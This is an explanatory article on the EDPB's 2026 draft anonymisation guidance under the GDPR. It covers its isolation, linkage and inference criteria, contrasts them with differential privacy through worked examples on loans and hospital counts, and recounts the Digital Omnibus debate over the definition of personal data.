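Another of the draft's examples shows how much judgment the contextual approach requires. A research institute has a table of diagnoses with each patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Someone who knows these facts about Alice, and knows she is in the table, could learn something about her diagnosis. The institute protects the table well but assumes it might leak one day. It considers its own staff, accidental recipients, hackers, public authorities and anyone they might pass the table to, and concludes that none of them would know whose records the table contains. Alice's relatives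 might know she is in it, but the institute considers them extremely unlikely to receive the leaked table.

This conclusion seems fragile. The institute's own list includes hackers who might steal and distribute the table, and if they posted it online, Alice's relatives could read it. Chatzitheodorou, in *It's all 'relative'*, identifies another problem with sharing genetic data. Even if a patient's relatives never receive the dataset, someone else may be able to identify the patient from the relatives' genetic information. A stranger could, for example, find a cousin's DNA on a genealogy website.

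### The three criteria

Both approaches use the same three criteria. The first, No Record Isolation, requires that no combination of values in the data belongs to only one person. This is like k-anonymity with k = 2, except that it treats every attribute as something an adversary might know. The Netflix data would fail, because almost every subscriber had a unique set of ratings.

The No Linkage criterion concerns whether a record can be matched with other data about the same person. Answers to an opinion survey will probably meet it if they include no demographic details and nobody has recorded similar answers elsewhere. Adding errors to the data may not be enough to prevent a match. The EDPB cites Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack on the Netflix ratings and warns that it is hard to tell whether the errors are large enough.

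The third criterion, No Inference, also applies to statistics and AI models, which may contain no individual records. It prohibits inferences that are both "specific" and "meaningful". An inference is specific if it is about one identifiable person. It is meaningful only if it could affect that person's rights or interests, relies on the released data, and could not be drawn from general knowledge or facts about the population.

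Suppose a company runs an anonymous survey in which employees score its culture out of 5, and a line manager sees how many team members gave each score. If everyone on the team took part and nobody gave more than 3, the manager knows that every member was critical, even though the count contains no names or individual answers.

An inference violates the criterion if it is accurate and reliable enough for someone to treat the person differently, even if it isn't certain. The EDPB describes an adversary who estimates the salaries of all the employees in a large organisation but gets only one right, with no way to tell which. This doesn't violate the criterion, because the adversary can't use the correct estimate against anyone in particular.

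Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. Data that fail one may still be anonymous, but the publisher has to investigate further. For instance, an adversary may match a record with another dataset and still be unable to tell whose record it is.

### With and without one person's record

In the EDPB's example of a permitted inference, a bank has an anonymised table of old loans. In the table, people with a particular combination of attributes often failed to repay. The bank applies this pattern to a new applicant, who is not in the table, and concludes that she is a high risk. The bank may refuse her a loan, but the inference doesn't make the table any less anonymous, because it comes from other people's records. The conclusion about her is still personal data, so the GDPR applies to how the bank uses it.

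The EDPB therefore doesn't treat population patterns as leaks, though privacy researchers disagree about whether they are. In the parable about Terry Gross, the average height of Lithuanian women is the same with or without her record, so publishing it doesn't violate the EDPB's criterion, even if an adversary can use it to work out her height.

An inference about someone in the data is harder to classify. Suppose Alice is one of the bank's past borrowers. The EDPB recommends tracing how an adversary reached a conclusion about her. If this isn't possible, the bank can make a second release from the same data without her record. If the adversary can draw the inference equally well from the second release, the inference doesn't depend on her record. If the bank has deleted the original data, it can instead try to show that the inference could have come from general knowledge or facts about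 the population.

Suppose Alice failed to repay her loan. The table shows what share of borrowers with her attributes failed to repay, depending on how many there are.

| Borrowers with Alice's attributes | Failed to repay | Rate with her record | Rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 120 | 30.0% | 29.8% |
| 20 | 6 | 30.0% | 26.3% |
| 10 | 3 | 30.0% | 22.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | No estimate |

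The inference barely depends on Alice's record if there are 400 borrowers, but depends on it completely if she is the only one. The EDPB sets no cut-off between these extremes and refers only to a "significantly different" belief.

Differential privacy also compares releases with and without one person's record, but it uses ε to limit how much they can differ. The EDPB's test has no equivalent of ε, so two careful assessors could disagree about the row with ten borrowers.

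Comparing two releases can also mislead if the mechanism adds noise. A hospital that publishes a count with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 might get 107 with Alice's record and 92 without it. The gap of 15 is not evidence of a leak, because two runs on identical data would typically differ by about 20. The hospital has to compare the probabilities of the possible outputs with and without her record, as differential privacy does.

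Differential privacy also has to hold for every possible dataset, whereas the EDPB's comparison uses only the actual one. If a ward has 15 hepatitis patients and the hospital rounds to the nearest ten, it publishes 20 with the last patient's record and 10 without it, so the comparison detects the leak. With 18 patients, it publishes 20 either way. The hospital could then conclude that its rounding is safe and expose a patient the following year if the count falls to 15.

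Publishers also need to know how much protection remains after several releases. The EDPB tells them to consider other datasets that an adversary could combine with theirs, and to test again after a possible match. But without a number for the privacy lost in each release, they can't add up the losses as they can with ε.

Closely related records cause a different problem. If a hospital publishes the exact number of cases in Bob's household of ten, where either everyone is ill or nobody is, deleting his record changes the count from 10 to 9. Anyone who knows how the disease spreads can still infer that he is ill. The comparison test would permit this inference because it doesn't depend on his record. But the definition of a meaningful inference seems to prohibit it, because the EDPB defines the population at large as a large group whose characteristics come from a sample, and Bob's nine housemates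 are clearly not such a group.

### The consultation and the definition of personal data

The EDPB held a stakeholder event in December 2025, before writing the draft. Its *Report on Stakeholder Event on Anonymisation and Pseudonymisation* (2026) lists 115 participants, including 61 from companies and business associations and 8 from NGOs and consumer organisations. The public consultation on the draft ran from 8 July to 30 October 2026, and the EDPB plans to publish the replies. As of early December, it had not published a final version.

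EU lawmakers have been debating whether to change the GDPR's definition of personal data. The European Commission proposed a new definition in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Under this definition, information would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't realistically identify the person, even if another organisation could. It would not become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient might identify the person. This second rule goes further than *EDPS v SRB*, which makes data indirectly personal for an organisation that passes them to someone able to identify people.

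The Commission also wanted the power to specify when pseudonymised data fall outside the GDPR. The EDPB and the EDPS objected to both changes. In their joint opinion, quoted in IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they recommended that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They also argued that the Commission shouldn't decide which data the law covers.

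The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed both changes from its draft in February 2026. It announced its final negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. A Council working paper describes a new article that would make part of the identifiability test binding and require the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people.

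The D9+ business federations (2026), from eleven countries including Ireland, Spain and Poland, wanted the Commission's version and warned that removing the new definition would undermine the package's aim of simplifying the law. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects that the regulators who enforce the law would also define its scope. The concern is reasonable, because deciding which adversaries are realistic largely determines which data the GDPR covers. But courts can overrule the regulators, as the CJEU did when it rejected the EDPS's view of coded data.

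EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, worries about the opposite mistake, which is treating too much data as anonymous. Its *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) welcomes the removal of the new definition but warns that an explanatory passage in the Council's text could still encourage companies to do this. EDRi points out that companies can often identify people in pseudonymised data by combining datasets or sharing them.

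*Context Is Not a Loophole*, a digidata blog post defending the contextual approach, replies that stricter rules may not help the people in the data, because organisations may keep using personal data if anonymisation becomes too unattractive. That is plausible for a hospital that needs detailed records anyway, but it doesn't answer EDRi's point that some of the data organisations call anonymous may still identify people.

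The Council and the European Parliament can't start negotiating until the Parliament has its own position. It had not agreed on one by 25 October 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. In *Ranking*, the Austrian privacy group noyb analyses more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament have proposed to the package's privacy rules.
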